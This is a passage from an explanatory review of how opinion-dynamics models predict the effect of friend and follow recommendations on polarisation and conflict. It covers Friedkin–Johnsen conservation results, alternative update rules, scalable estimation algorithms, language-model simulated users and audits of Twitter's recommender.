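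The law does not apply to P and D separately. D rose from 0 to 44/49 in the example because the introduction created the network's only tie between opponents. P can rise too. In *Towards Consensus*, Rácz and Rigobon (2022) give an example with the innate opinions 0, 0.4 and 1. The users at 0 and 1 share a tie and express 0.333 and 0.667. If the user at 0 also connects to the moderate at 0.4, the three expressed opinions become 0.35, 0.375 and 0.675. The average stays at 0.467, but the moderate moves further from it, as does the user at 1, whose only neighbour has moved up. P rises from 0.0622 to 0.0654, while C falls slightly, from 0.1733 to 0.1717.

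Rácz and Rigobon derived the exact condition for this. For a tie of strength 1, we can write it with a second set of opinions, y = (I + L)⁻¹z, which is the result of running the model again with the expressed opinions as the innate ones. P falls only if

2(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (zᵢ − zⱼ) > |(I + L)⁻¹b|² / (1 + r)

In the three-user network, the user who starts at 0 expresses a lower opinion than the moderate (0.333 against 0.4) but has a higher y (0.444 against 0.4), so the left side is negative and P rises. By contrast, P always falls when the new tie joins two people with different opinions and exactly the same neighbours. In the model, such a tie changes only those two people's opinions, although it might seem to strengthen an echo chamber.

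Rácz and Rigobon prefer to minimise polarisation P alone. They argue that disagreement D grows with the number of ties and P with the number of users, so C consists mostly of disagreement in a dense network. But minimising P is harder, and a recommender that minimises it must check each suggestion for harm.

The guarantee that C cannot rise also depends on ties being mutual, but follows on X are one-way. Suppose 100 people follow a local journalist, and all 101 have an innate opinion of 0. The journalist accepts a suggestion to follow a commentator whose opinion is 1 and who follows nobody. The journalist moves to 1/2 and the followers to 1/4. If we count the squared difference in opinion for every follow, C rises from 0.99 to about 7.1, mainly because every follower now disagrees with the journalist. A people recommender for X that relied on the formula would have predicted that C would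 fall.

The formula also treats a new tie as extra attention. But someone who follows another account without spending more time reading will see less of everyone else, so their old ties weaken. Chitra and Musco avoid this by holding each user's total tie strength fixed. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) reports that deleting a tie raises C by an amount roughly proportional to the squared gap between the two users' opinions. A recommender that swaps a user's tie to an opponent for one to an ally can therefore raise conflict, because the new tie offsets little of the increase from deleting the old one.

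This happened in the forum with ten bridging members. Suppose the camps' innate opinions are 1 and −1, the ten bridging ties are mutual, and the members of each camp influence each other so strongly that each camp voices a single opinion. C is then 166.7. Losing one bridging tie raises it by 2.8, so adding up ten separate tests would give a rise of 28, but losing all ten ties raises it by 33. A recommender that uses the formula therefore has to recalculate it as people accept suggestions.

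### A paradox about happiness

Wang and Kleinberg call U the users' unhappiness, following Bindel and colleagues' idea that people are uncomfortable when they differ from their friends or depart from their own beliefs. Under this interpretation, the conservation law means that any change in the network that reduces conflict increases users' unhappiness by the same amount. Wang and Kleinberg call this a paradox and do not resolve it.

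Much of the paradox comes from what U counts. A user who changes their mind after hearing a good argument adds as much to U as one who gives in to pressure. U is also zero in a network with no ties, and in the four-user network before the introduction, where both pairs heard only agreement. Minimising U would mean cutting people off from anyone who might influence them. Bindel and colleagues derived this measure from the averaging rule without asking people how they felt, so the law isn't evidence that depolarising a platform would make its users miserable.

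The result also changes with the way we add up the discomfort. Bindel and colleagues count each disagreement twice, since the people at both ends feel it. The total is then

2D + Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)² = sᵀs − P

which trades off against polarisation instead of conflict. When the user at 0 connected to the moderate in the three-user network, this total fell from 0.444 to 0.441, and conflict fell too. Counted this way, a new tie can reduce both conflict and unhappiness, although in this case polarisation rose.

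### Redesigning the whole network

In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, Cameron Musco, Christopher Musco and Charalampos Tsourakakis looked for the best possible network instead of judging one tie at a time. They kept everyone's innate opinion and the total strength of all ties fixed, and let an algorithm redistribute that strength among all pairs of users. They proved that C is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the tie strengths, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the true minimum. The guarantee can fail if the designer gives P and D different weights, for example because polarisation seems the greater harm.

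They applied the method to 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election and 556 Reddit users who discussed politics. They report that C fell from 199.84 to 30.11 on Twitter, with the strength spread thinly over 120,000 ties, and from 138.02 to 0.0022 on Reddit, which is the roughly 60,000-fold reduction.

A reduction that large is impossible in the model. Wang and Kleinberg proved that connecting people can divide their conflict by at most one plus the largest combined tie strength of two connected users. The Reddit network has 8,969 ties, so that combined strength can't exceed 17,938, and no redesign could reduce conflict more than 17,939-fold. The average opinion, which no network can change, may have inflated the starting figure. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average just below 0.5 among 556 users would contribute about 138 alone. The Twitter figure also looks wrong, because 548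 users on that scale can't have a conflict above 137. The proof that the method finds the minimum still holds, but the reported improvements are not reliable.

A more useful result in the paper is a proof that a sparse network can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, with a number of ties that grows only in proportion to the number of users. In the experiments, an algorithm cut the Twitter design to 3,455 ties and the Reddit design to 7,521, both fewer than in the original networks, with almost no change in C. The researchers had expected to find two distinct groups in the optimal networks, but these networks looked closer to random ones.

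No platform could impose such a design. Rácz and Rigobon, who allow only a few changes, point out that users might be upset if a platform rewired all their connections. The Reddit ties are also weak evidence of influence, because they join people who posted in the same two non-political forums, whether or not those people ever read each other's posts.

### Calculating the prediction for millions of users

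Those optimisations took a couple of hours for about 550 users. Inverting I + L exactly, which is only part of the work, takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of users, as Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model*. For ten million users, that is about 10²¹ steps. Faster methods approximate the expressed opinions without computing the inverse. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) writes polarisation, disagreement and the shift from innate opinions as quadratic forms, so all three can be computed from one solution for z.

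Many of these methods use random walks. A walker starts at user i and, at each user k it reaches, including i, stops with probability 1/(1 + dₖ), where dₖ is that user's number of ties. Otherwise, it moves along a random tie. User i's expressed opinion equals the average innate opinion of the users at whom the walkers stop. In the four-user network after the introduction, 6/7 of the walkers that start at user 1 stop at user 1 or 2 and 1/7 stop at user 3 or 4, so user 1's expressed opinion is 6/7 − 1/7 = 5/7. Sun and colleagues proved that the average number of steps in a walk from a random user equals the average number of ties per user, regardless of the network's size.

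They save further steps by ending a walk as soon as it meets the path of an earlier one. With loops removed, the paths form rooted trees like those in Wang and Kleinberg's forests, so the same sample can be used to estimate both the opinions and the distance r. On five networks with up to 7.5 million users, estimates from 1,000 samples were within about 3% for P, but the errors for D ranged from 4% to 14%. The method calculates D by subtracting one large total from another, which magnifies small errors. An earlier random-walk method, from *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (2024), also had errors below 4% for every measure except disagreement.

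Sun and colleagues ran their largest test on a Twitter network with 41.7 million users and 1.2 billion ties, where their method was about five times as fast as the earlier one. The standard solver they used to check accuracy could not handle a network of that size, so the error there is unknown. They also generated the innate opinions at random, so their tests measure speed and numerical accuracy but don't show whether the predictions fit real people.

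Other recent methods offer firmer guarantees. Feng, Li and Peng (2025), in *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Diagonally Dominant Systems and Applications to the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, estimate one user's opinion to within an error ε with a number of look-ups that grows as

((W + 1) / ε²) · log(1/ε)

where W is the largest total tie strength of any user. The number of users does not appear, and Feng and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the dependence on W in the worst case. The guarantee is weaker for a network with celebrities, because a single account with millions of ties makes W enormous.

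Wang and colleagues compute their estimates without random sampling. Each user starts with an amount equal to their innate opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user with d ties adds a share 1/(1 + d) of this amount to their own estimate and passes an equal share to each neighbour. Users repeat this with what they receive until the amount each has left is at most a fraction ε of their innate opinion. Every estimate is then at most a fraction ε below the true value. The method also handles one-way follows, and Wang and colleagues ran it on networks with tens of millions of users.

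Even with these methods, a recommender cannot score every possible tie, since 41.7 million users form about 870 trillion pairs. Sun and colleagues started with a shortlist of 10,000 possible ties, added the one with the largest predicted fall in C, recalculated, and repeated until they had added 50. On Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, their method was more than 35 times as fast as an earlier one and reduced conflict by practically the same amount. Recommenders that suggest people to connect with already shortlist candidates for each user, so they could add the predicted change in conflict to each candidate's scores.

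## How the prediction depends on the model, and how models are checked against data

The Friedkin–Johnsen model guarantees that a new mutual tie never raises conflict, but some other plausible rules of opinion change do not. A recommender that relies on any one rule therefore needs evidence that its users follow that rule.

### The same introduction under four rules

Suppose users 1 and 2 hold the opinion 0.5 and share a tie, users 3 and 4 hold −0.5 and share a tie, and user 5 is neutral and has no ties. Conflict, P + D, is 1. A recommender can introduce user 2 to user 3, an opponent, or to user 5, a moderate. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the opponent is the better choice, because that tie would reduce conflict to 0.57, while a tie to the moderate would reduce it only to 0.91.

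Under bounded confidence, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In one version that *Opinion dynamics* describes, by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, two people meet at random and each moves part of the way towards the other if the gap between them is at most ε:

if |zᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ ε, new zᵢ = zᵢ + μ(zⱼ − zᵢ)

Here μ, which is at most 1/2, sets how far they move. If ε = 0.6, users 2 and 3 ignore each other. Their opinions stay the same, but the new tie joins two people who disagree, so conflict doubles to 2. The moderate is close enough to influence others, so users 1, 2 and 5 eventually agree on 1/3, and conflict falls to 0.83.

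People with opinions in between can also bring together opponents who ignore each other. In a version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, everyone simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within their limit, including their own. Suppose three friends hold opinions of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the limit is 0.5. After one round they hold 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and after two they all hold 0.4. Without the friend at 0.4, the other two would have stayed at 0 and 0.8.

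Biased assimilation assumes that people listen to everyone but give more weight to evidence for what they already believe. Pranav Dandekar and colleagues wrote this as a rule for opinions between 0 and 1:

new zᵢ = (wᵢzᵢ + zᵢᵇsᵢ) / (wᵢ + zᵢᵇsᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)ᵇ(dᵢ − sᵢ))

where wᵢ is the weight of the user's own opinion, dᵢ is the total strength of the user's ties, and sᵢ is the sum of the neighbours' opinions, weighted by tie strength. The exponent b is the bias. If b = 0, the rule is an ordinary average. If b = 1, a person at 0.75 counts support for their own side three times as heavily as support for the other, so evenly split neighbours leave their opinion unchanged.

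On this scale, the two camps start at 0.75 and 0.25. With all weights at 1 and no introduction, each like-minded pair gradually moves to its own extreme, and conflict reaches 4 on the original scale. If b = 0.3, the tie between users 2 and 3 prevents this and brings all four to the centre. If b = 1, both camps still become extreme, and the tie adds disagreement. In both cases, the tie to the moderate backfires because the pair draws user 5 to its own extreme.

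The last rule, repulsion, has people move away from distant opinions. Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard added a second threshold, r, to bounded confidence:

if |zᵢ − zⱼ| > r, new zᵢ = zᵢ + μ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

People whose opinions differ by more than ε but no more than r don't affect each other. If r = 0.8 and μ = 0.1, the first conversation between users 2 and 3 moves them from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.6 and −0.6. They then move their friends' opinions in the same directions, and all four users end up at the extremes.

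| Rule | Conflict with no new tie | With a tie to the opponent | With a tie to the moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 1 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Bounded confidence (ε = 0.6) | 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Biased assimilation (b = 0.3) | 4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Biased assimilation (b = 1) | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Repulsion (ε = 0.6, r = 0.8) | 1 | 8 | 0.83 |

These are long-run values. Only the Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps pulling people towards their innate opinions, so the other models may overestimate how far opinions would move on a real platform.

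### What experiments say about the rules

Laboratory experiments don't all support the same rule. In a study by Chacoma and Zanette that *Opinion dynamics* reviews, people who saw someone else's answer most often kept their own. Whether they changed it depended on how confident each person was, not on how far apart the answers were, which counts against bounded confidence. But in Balietti and colleagues' experiment on wealth redistribution, people who felt close to a peer were more likely to move towards the peer's opinion, which fits bounded confidence better.

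Evidence for repulsion is weak. Takács and colleagues found that people moved towards a source's opinion more often than away from it, and that neither distance between opinions nor dislike of the source reliably drove them away. A later experiment found slight signs of repulsion, but only when strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. Political arguments on X often combine the two, so a designer can't rule out repulsion there.

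A single change of opinion can also fit more than one rule. Suppose a user at −0.5 reads a post at −0.2 and moves to −0.6. The user may have recoiled from a milder view (repulsion), or the post may have supplied another argument for the negative side (directional updating). If the recommender next shows a post at 0.8, repulsion would move the user further down the scale, while directional updating would move the user up. The recommender would need data on the user's responses to posts on both sides to predict which will happen.

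### Whether ties or opinions divide first

The rules above change opinions while the rest of the network stays fixed, but real users also drop accounts they disagree with. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) combines both processes in a bounded-confidence simulation. It starts with 500 users whose opinions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each following about 15 others chosen at random. In every round, users see posts from the accounts they follow and up to ten recommended posts. Their opinions move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. Sometimes they also unfollow an account they disagree with and follow one whose recommended post they agree with.

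One recommender chose the posts closest to the user's opinion, and another chose posts by people who shared many contacts with the user. Zhao and colleagues compared them in 1,024 scenarios, with 36 runs of each. They described the order of events with a pathway index:

I_w = ∫ I_h dI_p

where I_h measures how far ties join people with similar opinions, and I_p measures how far opinions have split into groups. If I_p rises from 0 to 1 after the network has fully segregated, the index is 1. If opinions finish splitting before ties begin to segregate, it is 0.

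When users changed their opinions and their ties about equally readily, the opinion-based recommender tended to segregate the network before opinions split. Users whose opinions moved slowly had time to replace the accounts they disagreed with. With the recommender based on shared contacts, opinions more often split first. The pattern reversed in some cases where opinions changed much more readily than ties, so even within one family of models the order depended on the settings.

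Reposting mattered more than Zhao and colleagues had expected. When segregation came first, runs without reposting almost always ended in consensus, but a significant proportion of runs with it ended in separate camps. Reposting spread posts beyond direct follows, but in these runs it also made users replace accounts they followed 34% more often. An account could repost something its follower disagreed with, which gave the follower a reason to drop it.

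The index that gives an early warning depends on whether opinions split or ties segregate first. A recommender that monitors only P could miss a network whose ties are already segregating, and one that monitors only ties could react too late when opinions split first.

Zhao and colleagues recommend changing the algorithm over time. Early in a debate, it would recommend varied posts within each user's limit and make reposts less visible. Once the network had hardened, it would suggest people with shared contacts. The simulation gives little support for either step. Its opinion-based recommender chose the most similar posts available, not varied ones. The paper also describes its shared-contacts recommender as designed to maximise echo chambers, so it seems poorly suited to opening them up.

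### When wider contact sorts people by party

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg argues that contact beyond people's local groups can itself divide a society. His model produces this division without repulsion. Every successful conversation makes two people more alike, and the division comes from which people have those conversations.

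In a hypothetical example, two towns each have 50 supporters of each of two parties. Everyone in one town follows football and everyone in the other follows rugby, so political opponents in the same town have a sport in common. The residents then start talking online, mostly to members of their own party from both towns, and each party gradually settles on one sport. If the parties settle on different sports, each sport has as many followers as before, so P for sport is still 200 (coding football as 1 and rugby as −1). But sport now matches party, and political opponents no longer have a sport in common.

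Törnberg uses the term partisan sorting for the process in which more tastes and beliefs line up with party, so that people lose the differences that used to cut across the political divide. Interaction within local groups preserves those differences, because neighbours influence each other regardless of party. Digital media weaken that effect by bringing people into contact with similar people elsewhere.

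A people recommender therefore doesn't always improve matters by breaking up local communities. It could introduce football fans to rugby fans in another town, lower every echo-chamber index computed from opinions on sport, and still speed up sorting if users accept mostly suggestions from their own party. A safer design would preserve existing ties between neighbours of different parties and track how well party predicts opinions on other subjects. The argument rests on a simulation, which doesn't show how large this risk is on any platform.

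### Language models as simulated users

The simulations described so far represent each person with a few numbers. Researchers now also use language models to generate simulated users' actions in text, based on the posts those users see. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated 500 users with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They drew the users' profiles, which included age, income, religion, party and interests, from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters.

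At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. Each timeline had five posts from followed accounts and five from other users. Posts from other users were more likely to appear if they had been heavily reposted. On average across five runs of this basic platform, about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and the most popular tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

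They then tried six changes:

- Showing unfollowed accounts' posts in chronological order brought the largest account down from 203 followers to 56 on average. It didn't reduce partisan segregation, and it strengthened the link between extremity and influence.
- Favouring posts with few reposts also spread attention more evenly, though by less.
- Boosting posts from the other party had little effect, because users still engaged mostly with their own side.
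- Favouring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning raised the share of follows across party lines to about 13%. It also weakened the link between extremity and influence, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding biographies, left the network largely unchanged.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problem may come from how reposts build the follower network. People repost what provokes or pleases them, their followers discover the original author, and some follow that author too. However, half of each timeline on the basic platform favoured popular posts, so the paper overstates the platform's simplicity when it describes the problems as arising without recommendation algorithms. The chronological test better supports the claim about segregation, because segregation persisted after the researchers removed that preference.

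They also describe their results as upper limits on what the changes could achieve on a real platform. That is doubtful for the four ranking changes, which affected only the five posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Reranking the whole timeline might have a larger effect. The study measured follows and reposts, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinions or feelings would change.

Simulated users may also behave differently from people. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but all three models could reproduce the same stereotypes. *Opinion dynamics* reports that language models can reproduce average differences between groups while understating the variety within each group. A simulated Republican may therefore follow other Republicans more predictably than a real one would.

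Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, directly compared simulated users with people. They showed 13,835 agents, also run on GPT-4o-mini, feeds of 40 real posts from X. In some feeds, they replaced two or four posts with news from reliable outlets. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, the share of the agents' engagement that went to news rose by 1.33 points when two posts were replaced and 1.11 points when four were. The corresponding figure in a field experiment on YouTube was 1.36 points.

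The agreement is encouraging, but the YouTube experiment measured viewing, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. Neither figure measures polarisation. In the simulation, moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised news engagement about sevenfold compared with adding them at random positions. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of the agents' engagements were with the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model processes the whole feed as one long text and can give too much weight to its beginning. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the reranking effect. A designer testing a reranking method on such agents could mistake this bias in the language model for a benefit to users.

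### From small groups to online cascades

Researchers have tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on people, mainly in small groups that discuss a question face to face. All the members hear each other, and researchers can ask everyone for an opinion before and after each round. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks*, argue that people online instead encounter opinions through posts that others pass on, at different times and from a much larger group of people. In one 24-hour snapshot of Twitter, 50.7% of tweets were retweets and only 20.8% were original.

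Their version of the model changes opinions only when a repost arrives. A user publishes a post, and each follower has one chance to pass it on, with a probability that depends on the tie. Every repost carries the sharer's current opinion, and a user who receives it updates:

new zᵢ = h[(1 − γ)zᵢ + γzⱼ] + (1 − h)sᵢ

Here γ is the sharer's influence, h is the user's openness to change, and sᵢ is the user's innate opinion. If ties became active at random and researchers set h and γ appropriately, each user's opinion, averaged over time, would settle at the value the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen model gives. Reposts don't activate ties at random, so the two models can make different predictions.

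Biondi and colleagues report that their version of the model predicted opinions well on real Twitter cascades. In their simulations, cascades increased or reduced polarisation depending on how opinions spread. Well-connected users received posts early, before many other people had added their opinions, and were therefore harder to influence. Users at the edge of the network often failed to reach them, even when these users were numerous and all agreed. A recommender that uses the ordinary model may therefore overestimate the effect of a new tie between a popular account and a critic whose posts nobody passes on.

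### Fitting a model to behaviour

Before a platform can use any of these rules, it has to estimate the rule's parameters from what people do. *Opinion dynamics* calls this calibration and distinguishes it from validation, which means testing the fitted model's predictions. Most calibration methods search for the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

A sharp limit such as ε is awkward for this purpose, because a tiny change in it can make a possible action impossible. Researchers can replace it with a smooth curve, for example

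Pr(repost) = σ(10(ε − gap))

where σ(x) is again 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose a user reposts something 0.3 away from their own opinion and ignores something 0.8 away. If ε = 0.5, the chance of this pair of actions is 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.84. If ε = 1, it is only 0.12, so 0.5 fits better. Software repeats this calculation over millions of actions and adjusts ε until the fit stops improving. Researchers have used related methods to estimate the distance at which people start to move away from each other.

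Other researchers train a neural network to predict opinions and penalise it when its predictions depart from an opinion model's equations. This helps if data are scarce and the equations are roughly right, but any mistake in the equations also carries over into the predictions.

A model can fit the data well and still make wrong predictions. A repost shows that somebody liked a post but doesn't show that it changed their mind. And if the recommender has shown people only posts within 0.3 of their own opinions, the records contain almost no information about how they respond to posts 0.8 away. Ordinary platform data are therefore least useful for predicting what happens when a recommender introduces opponents to each other.

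Validating a model requires data on behaviour that researchers did not use to fit it, preferably from a later period. The model should also beat a forecast that nobody changes their mind. Since people in experiments most often keep their opinions, that forecast could be right most of the time, and a model could match its accuracy without predicting any changes of opinion.

### When the data show only yes or no

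Platforms often see only whether a user supports something, not how strongly. In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) ask whether such data can test the model at all. They assume that a user answers yes if their opinion, a number between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold such as 0.5, and no otherwise.

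The method replaces the infinitely many possible starting opinions and levels of stubbornness with a finite grid. A logic solver then searches for a combination that reproduces the recorded answers to within a chosen error. If it finds none, even after allowing for the grid's coarseness, the platform can reject every set of parameters the grid represents. A match shows only that the Friedkin–Johnsen model could have produced the answers.

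Many combinations of starting opinions and stubbornness can produce exactly the same answers. In one test, Xing and colleagues simulated ten people, each with two possible starting opinions and four possible levels of stubbornness, which allows about a billion combinations. The solver could return several that matched every answer. Knowing roughly how stubborn each person was reduced the number of matching combinations.

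This ambiguity can prevent a recommender from predicting who will change their answer. Suppose one user has an innate opinion of 0.9 and another has 0.6. Both are surrounded by people who agree with them, so both always answer yes. Both then follow only an account whose opinion stays at 0, and give their innate opinion a weight of 60%. Their opinions become 0.54 and 0.36, and only the second user switches to no. Their earlier answers were identical, so the recommender could not have used them to predict which user would switch.

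The method also requires an estimate of who influences whom, and its guarantee assumes that few people are close to the threshold. On a contested issue, many undecided people may be close to it. Xing and colleagues tested the method only on simulated answers, with at most 200 people, and left tests on real data to future work.

### What a forecast should report

*Opinion dynamics* concludes that it is hard to say in general whether personalisation polarises people, because the outcome depends on both the algorithm and the rule for how opinions change. A single figure for the predicted fall in conflict hides this dependence. A system would show it more clearly by testing each suggestion under several such rules, using parameters that fit the platform's records, and reporting the range of predictions.

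The predicted change ranges from a fall of 4 to a rise of 7 for the introduction between users 2 and 3, and from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.8 for the introduction to the moderate. A designer who trusted only the Friedkin–Johnsen model would choose the opponent, while one who wanted to limit the worst outcome would choose the moderate or make no introduction.

The forecast should also give P and D separately, since a tie between opponents who ignore each other raises D and leaves P unchanged. It should include how closely opinions on different issues follow party, so that sorting can be detected. A platform could give more weight to rules that have predicted later behaviour well, but it shouldn't discard a rule just because the platform's data contain too few contacts between opponents to test it. If some of the remaining rules predict that a suggestion would help and others predict that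 it would harm, the platform should test the suggestion on a limited part of the network before offering it widely.

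## Recommending people to follow

Most systems that recommend people to follow look for accounts that a user is likely to accept, without estimating anyone's opinion. These accounts are easiest to find among the contacts of the user's contacts.

### Why ordinary suggestions close triangles

The simplest methods count the contacts two users share. The Jaccard index divides the number of contacts two users share by the number that at least one of them has. If two users have ten contacts each and share four, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The Adamic–Adar index gives a shared contact more weight if that contact has few ties, since sharing a friend who has a dozen friends is better evidence of a connection than following the same celebrity as millions of others. Accepting such a suggestion always closes a triangle between the two users and their shared contact.

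In the four-user network, users 2 and 3 shared no contacts before their introduction, so a Jaccard recommender would have scored the most useful ties at zero. After the introduction, the network is a chain from 1 to 4. The Jaccard index is then 1/2 for users 1 and 3, whose connection would lower conflict by 0.69, but 0 for users 1 and 4, whose connection would lower it by 0.95.

Other recommenders use random walks. Under personalised PageRank, an imaginary walker starts at the user, follows random ties and sometimes jumps back to the start. The recommender suggests the accounts the walker visits most. SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who To Follow" service, takes the accounts such a walker visits most and scores the accounts they follow. The walker can reach accounts several steps away, but most visits are still to nearby ones.

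A third group of methods represents each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that a model adjusts until it can tell connected pairs of users from random pairs. A graph neural network builds each user's list partly from the neighbours' lists, so users with the same neighbours get similar lists. The model then predicts a tie between them without an explicit rule about triangles.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, compared local and unrestricted searches for new contacts in an adaptive voter model, where people copy their contacts' opinions or replace contacts who disagree. In the unrestricted search, people could choose anyone who shared their opinion, while in the local search they could choose only friends of friends. Local search left the network more polarised and broke it into many small groups and isolated users, whereas unrestricted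 search usually produced two separate groups. The effect was strongest in clustered networks where people strongly preferred their own side. The comparison doesn't show what would happen without a recommender, because nobody on a real platform can search the whole network for people who agree with them.

### Mixed networks and divided ones

Cinus and colleagues compared simulated networks with and without recommenders. Each network had 400 users and about 5,500 follows. They varied how often users shared their community's opinion and how many follows were within communities. The recommenders used the Jaccard index, personalised PageRank, SALSA or similarity of opinion. Whenever a user accepted a suggestion, the simulation deleted one of their existing follows at random, to reflect limited attention. Opinions changed either by bounded confidence or by a rule under which people share evidence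 about a factual question. They ran each setting 500 times.

Every recommender strengthened echo chambers, as measured by the NCI, when most users shared their community's opinion but fewer than about 30% of follows stayed within communities. In such a network, users still follow many people who disagree with them, and the recommender gradually replaces those accounts. In networks already split into separate communities, the Jaccard recommender had little effect, while personalised PageRank and SALSA often reduced the NCI because they could recommend accounts in other communities. The recommender that matched opinions raised the NCI overall.

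These effects were often small. In the most mixed networks with widely shared community opinions, personalised PageRank raised the NCI by 0.08 under bounded confidence and by 0.02 under the evidence rule. Users' choices about whom to unfollow had a much larger effect than the recommendations. Making users more likely to unfollow accounts they disagreed with, instead of unfollowing at random, raised the NCI by 0.76 and 0.42 respectively.

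The apparent benefit in divided networks is also uncertain. In the runs without a recommender, all follows stayed fixed, so some of the difference may come simply from replacing follows, since even random suggestions would mix separate communities. In the most divided networks that Cinus and colleagues report in detail, personalised PageRank slightly raised RWC, the random-walk score, by 0.02 to 0.03.

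Cinus and colleagues also tried replacing some of the PageRank suggestions with random accounts, popular accounts or people with different opinions. The last option reduced the NCI most, and replacing even a small share of suggestions was enough to reverse the recommender's effect. The researchers acknowledge that real users may be unlikely to follow people who disagree with them.

### Twitter's recommender in 2022

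Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's Who To Follow recommender during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 automated accounts, four for each of five close Senate races. Each account began by following one candidate. Half of the accounts then followed everyone that Who To Follow suggested, typically four to six people twice a day. The other half followed accounts that their existing contacts had retweeted. Each account stopped adding people once it followed as many as a typical real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks. The researchers also collected data on 928 real followers for comparison.

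The recommender built more tightly connected networks than retweets did. Among the accounts followed by automated users that started from Democrats, 18% of all possible follows existed when the networks grew through recommendations, compared with 7% when they grew through retweets. For automated users that started from Republicans, the figures were 19% and 13%. Judged by structure alone, the recommender's networks looked more like echo chambers.

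The accounts followed under the recommender were more politically mixed. Of the accounts followed by automated users that started from Republicans, 20% leaned right under the recommender, compared with 79% under retweet-based growth and 43% for real followers. For automated users that started from Democrats, the shares leaning left were 41%, 51% and 47% respectively. False or misleading election stories made up 0.21% of the tweets in the Republican group's potential feeds under the recommender, compared with 0.74% under retweet-based growth.

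However, fewer allies did not necessarily mean more opponents. The researchers labelled an account left or right only if at least 80% of its election retweets went to influencers on one side, and called all others neutral. For the Republican group they report an index of 0.61, which they interpret as showing more cross-party ties. We get the same figure by counting everyone who didn't lean right, including neutral accounts, as an opponent (0.804 − 0.196 ≈ 0.61). The recommender favoured accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers, and many of these new contacts may have had little interest in politics.

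The result fits Larooij and Törnberg's suggestion that reposts help build partisan networks. But the audit had only 20 accounts, one of which Twitter suspended, and none of them posted or liked anything. They also accepted every suggestion, while real users choose which to accept. The findings describe Twitter in autumn 2022, and its users and algorithms have changed since. Restrictions on data prevented researchers from repeating the study.

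### Multiplying the benefit by the chance of acceptance

A suggestion that would bridge two camps achieves nothing if the user ignores it. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views*, therefore ranked suggestions by their expected effect:

expected fall in RWC = Pr(accept) × fall in RWC if accepted

Their network records who retweets whom, so accepting a suggestion means retweeting someone on the other side. To find the ties with the largest effect, they considered a dispute in which each side consists of one leader and a very large number of followers who retweet that leader. If the random walk has a 15% chance of restarting at each step, RWC is about 0.92 by their formulas. It falls to 0.51 if one leader retweets the other, but hardly changes if a follower retweets the opposing leader. The algorithm therefore considers only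 ties between the most retweeted users on each side, which also means it doesn't have to score every pair.

Leaders are the least likely to follow someone on the other side. In tweets about Obamacare, the version of the algorithm that ignored whether users would accept a recommendation suggested connecting Mitt Romney to Barack Obama. To estimate the chance of acceptance, Garimella and colleagues placed each user on a scale from −1 to 1, according to how quickly a random walk from that user reached each side's leading accounts. They divided the scale into ten bands and counted how often users in one band retweeted users in another whose tweets they could have seen. These estimates ranked a real tie above an absent one 79% of the time, compared with 60% for Adamic–Adar.

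When the method accounted for how likely users were to accept a suggestion, it suggested less famous people. The typical follower count fell from 50,729 to 36,160, and the overlap between the two accounts' retweeters rose from 0.029 to 0.063. On ten Twitter datasets, the reduction in RWC, assuming users accepted the suggestions, was only somewhat smaller than when the method ignored the likelihood of acceptance.

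This formula needs accurate probabilities, because a model can rank every pair correctly and still overstate the chance that opponents will connect, which would push unrealistic suggestions up the list. The risk is greater here because the estimates come from people who already follow someone on the other side, and they are probably more open than most. Some suggestions do look overoptimistic, such as pairing a gun-control organisation with a conservative radio host, or an Islamist blogger with a campaigner against the "Islamization of America". The researchers did not send any of these suggestions to users.

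The same multiplication works for conflict. In the four-user network, a tie between users 2 and 3 would lower conflict by 12/7. If users accept such a suggestion one time in twenty, its expected effect is 0.05 × 12/7, or about 0.09. A tie that would lower conflict by just 0.2 has a slightly larger expected effect, 0.1, if users accept it half the time.

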